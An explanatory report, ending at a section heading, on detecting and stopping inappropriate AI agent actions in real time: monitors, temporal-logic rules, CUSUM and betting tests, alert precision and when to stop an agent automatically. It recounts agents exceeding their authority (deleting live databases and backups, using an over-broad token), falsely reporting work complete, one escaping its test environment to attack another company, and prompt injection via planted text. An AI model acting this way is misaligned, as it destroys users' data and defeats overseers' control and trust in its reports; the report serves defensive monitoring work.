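# Detecting and stopping inappropriate AI agent actions in real time, and what people need to know when they intervene

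## What inappropriate agent actions are, and how a platform can respond

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, running code or sending messages. An agent can mistakenly delete a database, pay an invoice or enter another company's server before anyone knows about it, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it. Real-time oversight means noticing such actions as they happen, stopping them or their consequences, and giving the people responsible the information they need to take over. Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes the core of this oversight as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour, flags anomalies, and either halts the run or passes it to a human.

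In this report, the platform is the software and the organisation that run the agent and can observe, limit or stop it. The operator is the person who receives alerts about the agent and can intervene.

### How an agent runs

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the "agent loop", the basic cycle of the company's coding agent, Codex. The software around the model combines the user's instruction, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is only structured text: the name of a tool, its arguments and an identifier. The software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt under the same identifier, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a call, and one instruction can set off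 hundreds of calls.

So the software, not the model itself, changes things in the world when it executes the model's call. The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent system as a model plus software that equips it with tools. The document's questions cover only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves.

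In a hypothetical example, an engineer at an online shop types, "Clear out the old test tables." The agent has one tool that runs commands on the shop's database and another that manages its snapshots, which are stored copies that staff can use to restore lost data.

1. The software sends the engineer's sentence, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions to the model.
2. The model outputs a call to list every table whose name contains "test".
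3. The software runs the query and appends fourteen names to the prompt.
4. The model outputs calls to delete the tables one at a time. Eight go this way, all of them leftovers, and each time the database returns a success message.
5. The model outputs a call to delete `checkout_test`. This is a production table, meaning that the live shop depends on it: it stores orders from customers who are trying out a new checkout page.
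6. If the software executes the call, the table disappears in well under a second and the shop starts losing orders. The database returns the same success message as before.
7. When all fourteen tables are gone, the model outputs a call to delete their snapshots as well, to free up space, and then reports that the job is complete.

Between steps 5 and 6, the deletion is still a line of text that the platform can refuse to execute. After step 6, the signs that something went wrong are in the shop's error rate or the table's history of recent writes, not in the agent's input. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of instructions, reasoning, calls and results. A trace is the stored record of that trajectory, with times and identities.

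### When an action is inappropriate

An action is inappropriate if it falls outside the authority given for the task, breaks a stated rule, or causes harm even though nothing formally forbids it.

Authority is the least obvious of these because it differs from ability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent writes the list but also archives and deletes some messages itself. Nothing important is lost, but they still count this as a failure because she had asked only for suggestions. They write the delegation as a contract A = (I, C, O), where I is the instruction, C is the set of criteria for completing the task and O is the set of actions outside the agent's authority. A trajectory completes the task if it satisfies at least one member of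 C, and it breaks the contract if it contains at least one action from O. They judge these separately, so a trajectory can do both.

The shop's agent does. C contains removing the leftover tables, which the agent does. O contains deleting any table with live data and deleting snapshots, which nobody mentioned. A platform that checked only whether the agent finished its task would find nothing wrong.

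Outside a benchmark, though, nobody writes O down. The engineer types one sentence and the platform has to infer the rest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic substitute for human approval in the company's coding agent. Under its strict rule, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion. Without exceptions, the rule would also block a good deal of harmless work, so Anthropic exempts some actions, such as installing packages that the project already lists.

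It is easier to tell that an action is inappropriate when it breaks a stated rule. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", a ban on changes to production systems (Fortune, 2025). An agent can also cause harm without breaking any rule. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) describes a price-monitoring agent that sends so many requests that it overwhelms another company's service, even though each request may be permissible on its own.

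### What causes such actions

The same call to delete `checkout_test` could have any of four causes.

An inappropriate action could come from a misread instruction, as in the story above, where the agent treats "test" as a label for disposable data. Anthropic calls this an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how far an action reaches. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else, and tried to delete it.

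An agent can also understand its goal correctly but exceed its authority in pursuing it. The deletion of the snapshots is one example. Techzine reports another from the software company PocketOS, where an agent working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, ran into a problem with its credentials. It used a token that the company had intended for a narrow function but that in practice gave much wider access, and deleted the production database and all available backups. Sometimes an inappropriate action is an effective way to meet the goal. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

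The most extreme case in this category is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. However, Chocron and colleagues cite a recent instance of objectives diverging from the assigned mission, in which an OpenAI agent that had left its test environment broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. It is not clear that evidence available to a platform could settle this disagreement, since a platform has to guess at an agent's goals from its actions.

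Hostile text in the agent's input is a third cause. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of the user. For example, the description field of `checkout_test` might contain a planted instruction to delete the table. Harmless text can have a similar effect. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reports an unauthorised escalation after an agent encountered routine content that no attacker had planted. Cases like this are hard to separate from overreach.

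Finally, the fault may lie in the software around the model. The Australian Signals Directorate describes systems that check permissions once at start-up and keep relying on the result. Fortune (2026) reports that a small setup mistake on a new laptop led a coding agent to destroy the live environment of engineer Alexey Grigorev's website, including its database, when it should only have cleaned up duplicates. At the shop, a connection labelled "test" might point to the live server.

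The cause of an inappropriate action hardly matters when stopping it. As Anthropic notes about its own list of causes, the defence in every case is to block the action. The cause matters a great deal afterwards. The root cause is the earliest fault whose correction would have prevented the incident, and if that fault is an access token that grants too much access, more careful instructions won't fix it.

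### Before, during and after the action

To stop an agent from deleting a database table, a platform has to check the action before it takes effect. This is called an inline check, and it can be done by a fixed rule, a model or a person. Anthropic's system lets an agent read files freely and edit files inside the project, where version control lets people review the changes. Most other tool calls go to a classifier, a second model that compares the call with what the user asked for. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the tools' results from this classifier so that a persuasive rationale or planted text can't sway it.

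The name `checkout_test` matches the request, so an inline check that sees only the name might allow the deletion. A more cautious check might block it because the request is vague and the action destructive, but it would then block the thirteen legitimate deletions too, which would raise its false alarm rate, the share of appropriate actions that it flags. A check that could query the database would find that the table had received an order a minute ago. How well an inline check works therefore depends in good part on what it is allowed to look up, and each lookup keeps the agent waiting.

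During the run, a monitor (a rule, statistical test or model that examines the trajectory and can raise an alert) may detect that the shop's checkout began to fail right after a deletion. By then it is too late to save the table, but the snapshots can still be saved if the alert comes before step 7. The detection delay is the time or number of steps between the inappropriate action and the alert. Checks during a run can also detect patterns that no single call reveals, such as a failed login, which is ordinary by itself, followed by a search through configuration files for other people's keys. They can also screen what the agent receives. For example, Anthropic scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning when the text resembles a hijacking attempt.

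After a run ends, a platform can still find the damage, repair it and prevent the next case. Zhang and colleagues find damage in their test environment by comparing the final state of the files with their state at the start. A nightly comparison at the shop would show that fourteen tables were missing, one more than the staff expected. Sometimes the harm appears at a different organisation. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems, while OpenAI separately found anomalies in its own evaluation. Chocron and colleagues stress that the source was identified only when the two investigations came together.

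Partnership on AI recommends layering checks across the whole workflow, because no single control catches every failure.

### The range of responses

A platform that has noticed something can do more than stop the agent or let it run.

| Response | What the platform does | Effect in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Stores the call, its result, the time and the identity behind it | The table is lost, but staff can find out how |
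| Warn | Adds a caution to the agent's input or alerts the operator, and lets the run continue | The agent may inspect the table first, or may not |
| Ask for approval | Holds the call until a person answers | The table stays while the engineer reads the request |
| Pause | Suspends the run and keeps its state | The remaining tables and the snapshots stay, and the run can resume |
| Block | Refuses one call and tells the agent so | The table stays, and the agent moves on to the next |
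| Revoke credentials | Cancels the keys that give the agent access | Later database commands fail, including those of any other program that shares the key |
| Terminate | Ends the agent's processes | No new calls follow, though a command already sent may still finish |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier state of the data | The table returns as of the last snapshot, without the orders since |

The responses in the table are not ordered by severity. For example, if the live shop uses the same key as the agent, revoking it takes down the checkout more thoroughly than the deletion did. Platforms also combine responses. When Anthropic's system blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, it stops the agent and refers the matter to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. The right choice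 depends partly on the stakes and on whether anyone can undo the action.

### Detection, containment and repair

Detection ends with an alert. Containment prevents further effects by pausing the agent, cutting off its access or ending its processes. Repair corrects what has already happened, mainly through rollback. The three can fail independently. For example, a platform may detect the deletion of a table within a second and stop the agent within two, but be unable to restore the table because it has no copy.

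In *Remediation*, Vanlightly argues for treating repair as a separate requirement, relying largely on an incident with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A user asked the agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as though it had worked and destroyed the files by moving them one by one to a location that did not exist. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and declared this stage of the work complete. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never been created. Vanlightly concludes that an agent with false beliefs about the state of the world is a poor choice to repair the damage. The Replit case supports his conclusion, since the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he performed one anyway and recovered his data.

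Repair also needs preparation. Vanlightly lists journals that record each operation before it runs, versioned data that nobody can overwrite, and read-only backups. If the shop's snapshots had been read-only, step 7 would have failed harmlessly. Some effects can't be undone, such as an email that the wrong person has read. NIST asked industry a separate question about the state of "undoes, rollbacks, or negations for unwanted actions or trajectories". Staff also need to stop the agent before they restore anything. If they restore `checkout_test` while the agent is still running, the agent may delete it again because the name still contains "test".

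### Three questions, and what evidence can answer them

Anyone who runs such a platform must work out how to detect inappropriate actions immediately, when the platform should respond without waiting for a person, and what an alert must contain so that an operator can act quickly and later find the cause.

There is little settled practice to draw on. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, write that major regulators and developers now agree on the need for real-time monitoring, but that the infrastructure for it is not yet mature. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in the NIST study *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, find that even the terminology is at an early stage. The available evidence is of several kinds, which are useful for different things.

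Formal and statistical theory can show when the benefits of an automatic block outweigh its drawbacks, but someone must first supply the error rates and an estimate of the harm delay causes. Controlled experiments can supply these figures to some extent, because the experimenters know which actions were wrong and can run different monitors on the same trajectories. Rao and colleagues caution that tests before deployment mostly take place in controlled settings that miss the dynamics of real use, and that a model may behave differently on the same input.

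Figures from monitors in daily use reflect real work and are best for measuring precision, the share of flagged actions that turn out to be inappropriate, because staff can review the flags. Inappropriate actions that a monitor missed are much harder to count. Incident reports can show how long detection and containment took in a working organisation, but they cover only events that someone noticed and chose to publish, so they are little help in estimating how often such events happen.

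Answering the third question mostly requires studying people and records. Studies of operators can test whether an alert leads to a better decision or only a faster one. Studies of logs can test whether a trace is enough to find the root cause. At the shop, the trace would need to show that the agent never looked inside `checkout_test` before deleting it.

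## Rules and statistical tests for raising an alarm

A single rule against deleting anything without prior valid approval could have saved `checkout_test`. Rules like this suit actions that someone thought to forbid in advance. Other problems appear only as a gradual change over many steps, none alarming alone, and a platform needs a statistical test to detect them. Theory can show what either kind of alarm guarantees, as long as the theory's assumptions hold.

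### Writing a rule about the order of events

Runtime verification means checking a running program, event by event, against a precise specification. Engineers often write the specification in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The shop's rule needs two of them. G means "at every moment", and O means "now or at least once before":

G(delete → O approve)

In words, whenever a deletion happens, an approval has already happened. This is too permissive, because an approval for any table at any time would satisfy it. A better version names the table x and uses the operator S, "since", to deal with approvals that someone later withdrew:

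G(delete(x) → (¬withdraw(x) S approve(x)))

Now the agent may delete a table only if someone approved the deletion of that table and nobody has withdrawn the approval since.

A rule can also require the approval to be recent. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes AgenticRV, software that connects monitors of different kinds to the same agent. His example is an agent that repairs faulty computer systems. Before each repair, it must have received an approval within the last six steps and saved a copy of the system within the last three:

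repair → (O≤6 approval ∧ O≤3 copy)

### How the monitor keeps track

The monitor can update a stored state at each event instead of rereading the whole history. Ferrando defines a monitor as a set of states with a starting state, a function that turns the current state and a new event into the next state, and a function that turns the state into a verdict. For his rule, the state can be two counters, one for the steps since the last approval and one for the steps since the last copy. Each event adds one to both counters, except that a new approval or copy sets its own counter to zero. When the agent requests a repair, the monitor compares the approval counter with six and the copy counter with three.

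Applied to the shop, with snapshots as the copies and deletions in place of repairs, a run could look like this:

| Step | Event | Steps since approval | Steps since snapshot | Verdict on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval complete | 0 | none yet | |
| 2 | Agent requests a snapshot | 1 | none yet | |
| 3 | Snapshot complete | 2 | 0 | |
| 4 | Agent requests first deletion | 3 | 1 | Permit |
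| 5 | First deletion complete | 4 | 2 | |
| 6 | Agent requests second deletion | 5 | 3 | Permit |
| 7 | Second deletion complete | 6 | 4 | |
| 8 | Agent requests third deletion | 7 | 5 | Reject |

At this rate the engineer would have to approve again after every second table, so the choice of limits matters a great deal. Ferrando picked six and three only for illustration. The limits count events that reach the monitor, not minutes, so if the platform stopped passing on completed calls to save work, an old approval would look more recent than it is.

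Whether an agent can continue after a rejected request depends on what the monitor checks. If it checks whether every request so far was legitimate, one bad request violates that condition permanently, so the monitor blocks all later requests, including good ones. Ferrando instead has the monitor check whether the current request is legitimate given what has actually happened. The agent can then obtain an approval and try again, while a second monitor records the failed attempt.

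*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules without a hand-built set of states. Before each tool call, Agent-C translates the rule and the run so far into a logical formula. A solver, a program that works out whether a formula can be true, then checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rule. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

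This allows rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, close it". Opening a file doesn't violate the rule, because the agent may still close it. The agent violates the rule only if the file is still open when the agent tries to finish. Agent-C can then mark the run as ending in error, but it cannot go back and prevent the omission.

### What a rule guarantees

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has followed the rules so far, it will still comply after any call that Agent-C allows. Ferrando proves a similar result by induction. A run has broken no rules before its first action, and the monitor releases an action only if the resulting history is permitted, so the history is permitted at every point.

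The proof needs four assumptions:

- Every action with an effect passes through the check.
- The platform checks and executes actions one at a time.
- The monitor rejects every action that the rule forbids.
- The platform blocks the action if the monitor rejects it or fails to answer.

Each of these can fail in an ordinary deployment. If the shop's agent can also reach the database through a script with its own password, the monitor never receives the request. If the platform handles two requests at once, both may rely on an approval that was meant for one. Agent-C's guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the data it looks up. The shop's customers change that data all day, so a table could be empty when the monitor checks it and contain an order a moment later.

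The monitor must also receive enough information to apply the rule. Ferrando shows that no monitor can judge two histories correctly if they look identical to it but require different answers. He tested this with a rule that an agent may send a report on an incident only after an approval for the same incident. With full information, his monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When he removed the incident's identity, a report on one incident went out because of an approval for another. When he withheld the approval events instead, the monitors blocked both safe reports.

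The approval has to come from a source other than the agent, because the agent's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence that anyone did.

Speed is less of an obstacle. In Ferrando's benchmark, connecting one trivial monitor raised the time for a minimal agent step from 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to respond. A complicated rule or a monitor on another server would add to the delay.

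### What a rule can't express

These guarantees apply to the rule as written, which may differ from what people meant. One policy in Kamath and colleagues' tests requires a customer service agent to confirm a customer's identity, either by email or by name and postcode. The formal rule they print as an illustration mentions only email, so on its own it would block customers who gave their name and postcode. Another policy allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the formal condition checks whether the payment identifier contains "gift_card", which doesn't establish whose card it is.

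In their tests, Agent-C raised policy compliance to 100%, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. The theorem predicts this result if the formal rules match the policies. If a rule misstates a policy, Agent-C will enforce the incorrect rule just as reliably.

A rule can refer only to events and facts that the platform records. "Never delete anything that customers would miss" can't be written as a formal rule until someone decides which records to check. A rule also can't depend on a result that doesn't exist yet. The shop can't allow a deletion based on whether it ends up removing fewer than a hundred rows, but it can have the monitor count the rows first.

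Rules also catch only the problems that somebody foresaw. A rule would have caught the price-monitoring agent that overwhelmed another company's service only if someone had set a limit on the number of requests. Combining rules helps to some extent. Ferrando paired his temporal monitor with an ordinary program that inspects the text and destination of reports. In seven constructed runs, the monitor and the program each let through two of six unsafe requests when used alone, but none when used together.

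### Estimating risk before a violation

The rules above take effect only when the agent requests the forbidden action. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is meant to raise the alarm earlier, when the run is heading towards a violation. An expert describes possible situations with a few yes-or-no conditions and marks some of the situations as unsafe. Software then counts how often one situation followed another in past runs and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one. During a run, the monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and raises an alarm if this falls below a threshold θ.

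Suppose the shop has records of 100 runs in which a login failed. In 80 of them, the agent asked the engineer for help and nothing went wrong. In the other 20, it searched configuration files for other keys, and in 10 of those it then used a key that belonged to someone else. The probability of staying safe is therefore 90% after a failed login, but drops to 50% once the agent starts searching. With θ at 70%, the alarm comes during the search, before the agent has used someone else's key.

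Wang and colleagues also handle deadlines, such as "stop within 100 steps of a yellow light", by adding a countdown to the state. The yellow light starts the countdown and stopping clears it. If the countdown runs out, the monitor records a violation.

A higher θ brings earlier warnings but more false ones. Wang and colleagues measured this on simulated driving software. The software contains no language model, but the method needs only a sequence of situations. At a θ of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives. At 0.5 its false alarm rate was 75%, and at 0.7 it was 100%. These figures are rough because they come from only six scenarios. In one collision scenario, the monitor gave a third of a second of warning at 0.3 and almost 24 seconds at 0.7.

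The accuracy of the probabilities also depends on the records used to estimate them. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, but they calculated that the driving software would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to estimate the probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Even with enough runs, the estimate can be wrong if the conditions are badly chosen. For example, if the shop's conditions leave out how many tables the agent has already deleted, the chain will treat the first deletion and the fortieth alike.

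### Adding up small deviations

A platform can also look for a change in behaviour without describing any unsafe situations. It needs a score xₜ for each step t that measures how unusual the step is compared with healthy runs. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a classical method for detecting a change in such a sequence. It keeps a running total that starts at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

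The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation, so scores below k lower the total and scores above it raise the total. With k = 0.5 and h = 3, five scores could produce the following:

| Step | Score xₜ | Calculation | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | max(0, 0 + 0.2 − 0.5) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | max(0, 0 + 0.4 − 0.5) | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | max(0, 0 + 1.5 − 0.5) | 1.0 |
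| 4 | 2.0 | max(0, 1.0 + 2.0 − 0.5) | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | max(0, 2.5 + 1.8 − 0.5) | 3.8 |

The alarm comes at step five, although no single score exceeds 3. An alarm on individual scores with a threshold of 1.4 could have caught the change at step three, but it would also go off at every isolated spike. With CUSUM, a few quiet steps cancel out a spike. The total can't fall below zero, because a large negative total built up over a long quiet stretch would delay the alarm when a real problem began.

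After a change, the total rises at each step by an average of the mean score minus k, so the detection delay is roughly h divided by that difference. In the example, the last three scores average about 1.8, which is 1.3 above k. Dividing h, which is 3, by 1.3 gives a little over two steps, so the alarm comes on the third. At the shop, the agent could delete three tables in that time. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but the delay longer. CUSUM is better suited to gradual deterioration, such as an agent that gets stuck repeating itself, than to a single irreversible call.

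*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies CUSUM to agents. A small model learns from healthy runs to predict what the next step will look like, and the score is its prediction error. The monitor keeps separate totals for the text of each step, the language model's uncertainty about its words, and data about the action, such as which tool the agent used. The alarm depends on the largest total, because averaging them could hide a change that affects only one.

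To set h, Dubey runs the monitor on further healthy runs, records the highest total in each, and picks a value that only a chosen share of those totals, such as 5%, exceed. That share is the false alarm rate per run, but it applies only to similar runs. A longer run has more opportunities to cross the threshold by chance.

### Betting that something is wrong

Repeated checking also causes problems for ordinary statistical tests. If a platform applies a test with a 1% false alarm rate at each of 100 steps, and the results are independent, it will flag 63% of healthy runs at least once. A test by betting avoids this buildup of false alarms.

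Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at every step that something is wrong with the run, at odds that would be fair if the run were healthy. If a warning sign, such as repeating a command that then fails, appears at 20% of steps in healthy runs, one fair bet would triple the gambler's wealth when the sign appears and halve it when it doesn't, because 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If the sign appears five times in a row, the gambler's wealth goes from 1 to 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243.

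The platform chooses the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, α, and raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100 units, which the gambler reaches at the fifth step.

In a healthy run, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). To see why for α = 0.01, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 100. Because every bet was fair, the average final wealth over many healthy runs is still 1. Wealth can't be negative, so if more than 1% of those runs ended with 100 units or more, the average would exceed 1.

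The bound covers the entire run, so the platform can check the wealth after every step without increasing the risk of a false alarm. It holds even if the steps are dependent, as long as the probability of the warning sign at each step of a healthy run, given the earlier steps, never exceeds 20%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use this kind of test to decide when to stop an agent. They update the wealth E at each step by

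Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × e^(λXₜ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ)

where Xₜ is 1 if the warning sign appears and 0 if it doesn't, p₀ is its assumed frequency in healthy runs, and λ sets the size of the bet. (In the example above, p₀ is 0.2 and e^λ is 6.) They also learn the sign itself from past runs. Their software searches for combinations of simple conditions, such as tool errors and repeated actions, that are common in failed runs and rarer in successful ones.

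One test used the method on a coding agent that fixes software bugs, to stop runs that would fail, whether or not the agent did anything inappropriate. Although α was set to 1%, the monitor stopped 3 of the 22 test runs that would have succeeded (13.6%).

This is consistent with Ville's inequality, because α in Chen and colleagues' method covers only false alarms due to the gambler's luck. They separately allowed up to 10% of successful runs to show the sign more often than the level they took as normal, and they estimated that level from only 34 successful runs. According to a simplified formula in their paper, a sample this small adds at least 24 percentage points to the bound on false alarms, if the bound is to hold for nine out of ten possible samples. A platform that sets α to 1% therefore can't assume that only 1% of its healthy runs will be interrupted.

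The test can also be slow. The sign that Chen and colleagues learned is so common that they used a reference frequency of 78%. By their formula, each appearance increases the wealth by less than 7%, so the wealth takes 73 steps to reach 100 even if the sign appears at every step.

An alarm takes even longer if the sign is absent early in the run. In the simpler example, 20 steps without the sign reduce the gambler's wealth to about a millionth of a unit. The sign must then appear 17 times in a row for the wealth to reach 100, whereas five times would have been enough at the start. CUSUM avoids this problem because its total never falls below zero, but it has no such bound on false alarms. If a healthy run went on forever, ordinary fluctuations would eventually set off an alarm.

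### When the agent or the task changes

Statistical thresholds come from past runs, so they may stop working when the platform changes the model, the tools or the kind of task. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the runs within each group, successful or failed, are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if future runs differ systematically from past ones.

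In the betting example, suppose the shop switches to a model that retries commands more often, so the sign appears at 40% of healthy steps. The gambler's expected wealth now grows by half at every step (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5), and a healthy run that lasts long enough will almost certainly set off the alarm.

Dubey applied a CUSUM monitor calibrated on one model, Qwen 2.5, to another, Llama 3.1, with matched tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs and was barely better than chance at scoring failed runs higher than healthy ones. After recalibration on Llama 3.1, it scored the failed run higher in 88.5% of pairs.

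A wrong threshold can also make a monitor miss most failures, even when its scores are informative. On a collection of other teams' agents, the monitor ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly but detected under 5% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

Recalibrating Dubey's monitor for a new agent is quick, since fitting it takes under two seconds. It is harder to collect runs of the new agent that someone has confirmed to be healthy, and the platform has no reliable threshold until it has them. Rules are less affected by a change of model, since a deletion without approval is a violation whichever model requests it. But a change of tools can break them. For example, a rule about "delete" will no longer match if a new database tool calls the operation "drop".

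### Why most alerts can be false

Even a well-calibrated monitor can produce mostly false alerts if inappropriate actions are rare. Suppose a platform executes one million actions a day, of which ten are inappropriate. A monitor that detects 90% of the inappropriate actions and has a 1% false alarm rate on the rest would raise nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The operator would have to review more than a thousand alerts, on average, to find each true one.

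| False alarm rate per action | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision | Review time at one minute per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% | 167 hours |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9 | 8% | 1.8 hours |
| 0.0009% | about 9 | 9 | 50% | 18 minutes |

In general, if b is the share of actions that are inappropriate (the base rate), d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f the false alarm rate, then

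precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When b is this small, the false alarm rate affects the operator's workload far more than the detection rate does. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add one true alert a day, while lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove 9,900 false ones. The formula doesn't account for damage, though, and the one missed action could delete the shop's orders.

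The same arithmetic makes it hard to infer a monitor's precision in real use from its precision in experiments. In Chen and colleagues' test, 98 of 120 runs failed without intervention. Of the 32 runs the monitor stopped, 29 would have failed, a precision of 91%, despite a false alarm rate of 13.6%. If only one run in a thousand failed and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 0.2%.

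The number of false alerts also depends on whether the false alarm rate is per action or per run. If the million actions belong to 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, a rate of 1% per run produces about 100 false alerts a day, as many as a rate of 0.01% per action.

A second monitor that checks only the flagged actions can reduce the number of alerts. If it confirms 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, the 10,000 false alerts shrink to 100 and the nine true ones to about eight. This works only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both classify deletions by table name, they will tend to flag the same harmless ones, and the second will remove far fewer false alerts.

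## When a system should act before a person has looked

If a deletion takes less than a second and an operator needs ten minutes to read the alert, the operator will always be too late to prevent it. The platform therefore has to weigh the harm that could happen during the wait against the legitimate work that a needless stop would disrupt. Stopping the agent automatically may be justified even when only 8% of the monitor's alerts are right.

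### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

In a September 2025 paper, Partnership on AI names three factors that determine how robust failure detection should be. Stakes are how serious a failure's consequences could be. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct or undo a failure. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. The framework is meant for agents that act autonomously over several steps, where new errors can compound those of the underlying model.

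| Factor | More need for detection | Less need for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handling sensitive personal or financial data, creating legal liability through messages, working in a regulated high-risk field or where someone's health or safety is involved, changing critical code | Writing biographies, CVs or websites, scheduling, summarising |
| Reversibility | Making payments, deleting or overwriting data, sending messages | Using another company's service that allows some reversals, working in a test environment |
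| Affordances | Choosing and chaining tools freely, remembering earlier sessions, planning at length | Following predefined workflows with predefined tools, remembering only the current episode |

Whether an action can be undone may change during a run. At the shop, staff can restore most of a deleted table as long as its snapshot exists, so deleting the snapshot makes the earlier deletion irreversible too. A platform that classified each action only once, in advance, would miss this.

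The actions available to an agent affect how its failures spread. An agent with a fixed workflow can fail in only a limited number of ways, but one that chains tools freely can turn a small error into a series of larger ones that are harder to notice.

Layered checks can catch what a single check misses. The case for them is stronger when the stakes are high, when actions can't be reversed, or when the agent can take many kinds of action. But Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators.

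Partnership on AI also draws on the car industry, which assesses a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it. Hazards from agents are often hard to control, because an action can finish before the operator receives an alert.

The three factors help a company decide where to spend its monitoring budget, but they don't set a threshold for when a platform should stop an agent without asking.

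### When acting first pays

When a monitor flags an action, let p be the probability that the action is inappropriate, L the loss prevented by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and C the loss caused by interrupting legitimate work.

If the platform acts immediately, it interrupts legitimate work with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it waits, the expected cost is pL. Acting immediately is cheaper when

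pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

Say C is $200, the cost of an engineer's time to investigate a stopped run and restart it. If the flagged action could destroy $50,000 worth of order data, the threshold is 200/50,200, or about 0.4%, so the platform should stop the agent even if 99 out of 100 such alerts are false. If the action could only mislabel some products, which would cost $50 to fix, the threshold is 200/250, or 80%, and the platform should usually leave the decision to a person.

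Whether a monitor should be able to stop agents automatically can depend on its false alarm rate. In the earlier example of a million actions a day, the monitor raised nine true alerts. If each prevents a $50,000 loss, automatic stops save $450,000 a day. If each false stop costs $200, a false alarm rate of 0.01% means roughly 100 false stops costing $20,000 a day, which is well worth it. At a rate of 1%, the 10,000 false stops cost $2 million, which is more than the automatic stops save.

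L also depends on how long the person would take to respond. Suppose an agent may be overloading a supplier's server, at a loss of $100 a minute. If an operator responds within a minute during the day, L is $100 and the threshold is 67%. If the only operator on call at night takes an hour, L is $6,000 and the threshold is about 3%. The same alert could therefore justify an automatic stop at night but not during the day.

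### Uncertain probabilities and losses without a price

The platform rarely knows p exactly, but it often doesn't need to. If p is between 1% and 20% and L is $50,000, stopping the agent is the right choice anywhere in that range. A better estimate of p helps only when the range includes the threshold.

When the threshold is very low, though, it takes a lot of evidence to show that automatic stops do more harm than good. If staff review 500 alerts and find them all false, p could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), above the 0.4% threshold. They would need about 750 false alerts in a row to show that p is below the threshold. They should also estimate p separately for different kinds of alert. If alerts about deletions are often right and alerts about file reads almost never are, the average is misleading for both.

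Some losses have no obvious price, such as the exposure of a patient's medical record. Here it helps to rearrange the formula to find the loss at which stopping becomes worthwhile:

L > C(1 − p) / p

With C at $200 and p at 1%, the break-even loss is $19,800. The company then only has to decide whether exposing the record would be worse than losing $19,800, which is easier than putting an exact price on the exposure. It may still decide wrongly if it counts only its own losses, because the patient bears much of the harm while the company pays for the interruptions. For the most serious losses, a company may prefer to forbid the action without calculating.

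### When the stop itself does damage

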